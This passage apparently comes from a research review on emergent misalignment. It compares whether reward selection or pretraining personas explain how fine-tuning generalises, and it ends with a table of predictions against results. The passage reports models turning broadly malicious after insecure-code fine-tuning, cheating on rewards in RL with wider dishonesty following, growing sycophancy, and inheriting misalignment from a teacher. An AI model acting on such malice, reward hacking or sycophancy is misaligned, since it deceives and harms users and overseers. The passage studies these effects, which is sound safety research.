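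On the hardest task, the spread of misaligned answers to other topics rose from about 7 to 15 percent as the share of such answers in pretraining grew. On the easiest task, it stayed between 15 and 18 percent. Pretraining data can therefore change how far a behaviour spreads, but the effect depended on how well the model had learned the task.

*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* varied the order of the training data for two-layer networks that learned to copy either the first or the last token of a string. Some networks trained on an equal mixture of the two tasks throughout, while others started with a nine-to-one mixture that gradually became equal. The networks were then trained to refuse one task. Those trained on the equal mixture throughout often refused the other task too, especially early in the refusal training, while those that started with the uneven mixture rarely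 did.

The reason seems to be how the networks had organised the tasks. After equal training, disabling one component cut accuracy to 52 percent on one task and 43 percent on the other. After uneven training, it cut accuracy to 2 percent on one task but left the other at 99 percent. Refusal training used these existing components, so refusal spread to both tasks when they shared one. The comparison is imperfect because the uneven networks also saw more of one task overall, and only 22 of the 100 equally trained networks had learned both tasks well enough to be included.

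Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small networks on the same statements about the distances and other relations between 5,175 cities. The networks differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data, and all reached a similar pretraining loss. Yang and Park then fine-tuned them to calculate angles between cities that were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and tested them on sets of cities that mixed the two groups.

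On the mixtures, the best accuracy ranged from 7 to 50 percent, although the typical network scored 89 percent on new questions like those in its fine-tuning data. The random choices in pretraining mattered much more than those in fine-tuning for most of the networks examined. Only some had formed a good internal map of the cities, and neither pretraining loss nor ordinary accuracy distinguished them from the rest.

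To test the cause, Yang and Park trained two poorly performing networks to match the internal activity of one that performed well. This raised the two networks' accuracy on mixtures to 28 and 27 percent, whereas training them to match the better network's outputs left it at about 7 percent. Matching internal activity also improved a 160-million-parameter language model's generalisation on a two-step reasoning task from 25.6 to 40.3 percent.

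This supports the importance of pretraining but complicates the idea of a likely author. The data were identical, so the text cannot explain why the networks generalised differently. The prior did not capture what made them differ, as may also have happened with the answer formats in *Echo Chamber*.

None of these experiments shows that ordinary pretraining text controls emergent misalignment, and none of Tice and colleagues' four models consistently resisted harmful fine-tuning. A sharper test would be to pretrain two models on text that differs only in who writes insecure code, with careless students in one version and criminals in the other. If the persona account is right, fine-tuning on insecure code should make the first model careless and the second malicious.

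### Predictions and results

The table treats reward selection without any added guess about computations, unless the entry includes one. "(After)" marks a prediction that advocates made only after they knew the result.

| Case | Reward selection | Pretraining pull | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code that nobody asked for | None | Broad malice (after) | Broad malice |
| Insecure code requested for a class | None | No broad malice (after) | No broad malice |
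| Unpopular tastes | None | A hostile character (after) | Some misalignment |
| Conversations that activate a sycophancy vector | None | More sycophancy | More sycophancy |
| Harmful content in a different format | Less spread if the computation differs (after) | Same character, similar spread | About half as much misalignment on average |
| Cheating rewarded in RL | More cheating | A generally dishonest character (after) | Wide misbehaviour at Anthropic, narrower at OpenAI |
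| Cheating under a permissive instruction | Same side effects, or fewer if the computation differs (after) | Fewer side effects | Far fewer side effects |
| Harmless text from a misaligned teacher | Depends on hidden ties to the teacher's scores (after) | No misalignment | Misalignment, if the models share a base |
| Same fine-tuning, different pretraining data | Same generalisation | Different generalisation | Different in a small artificial model, no consistent difference in Tice and colleagues' models |
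| Same fine-tuning and data, different random seeds | Same generalisation | Same generalisation | Accuracy from 7 to 50 percent |
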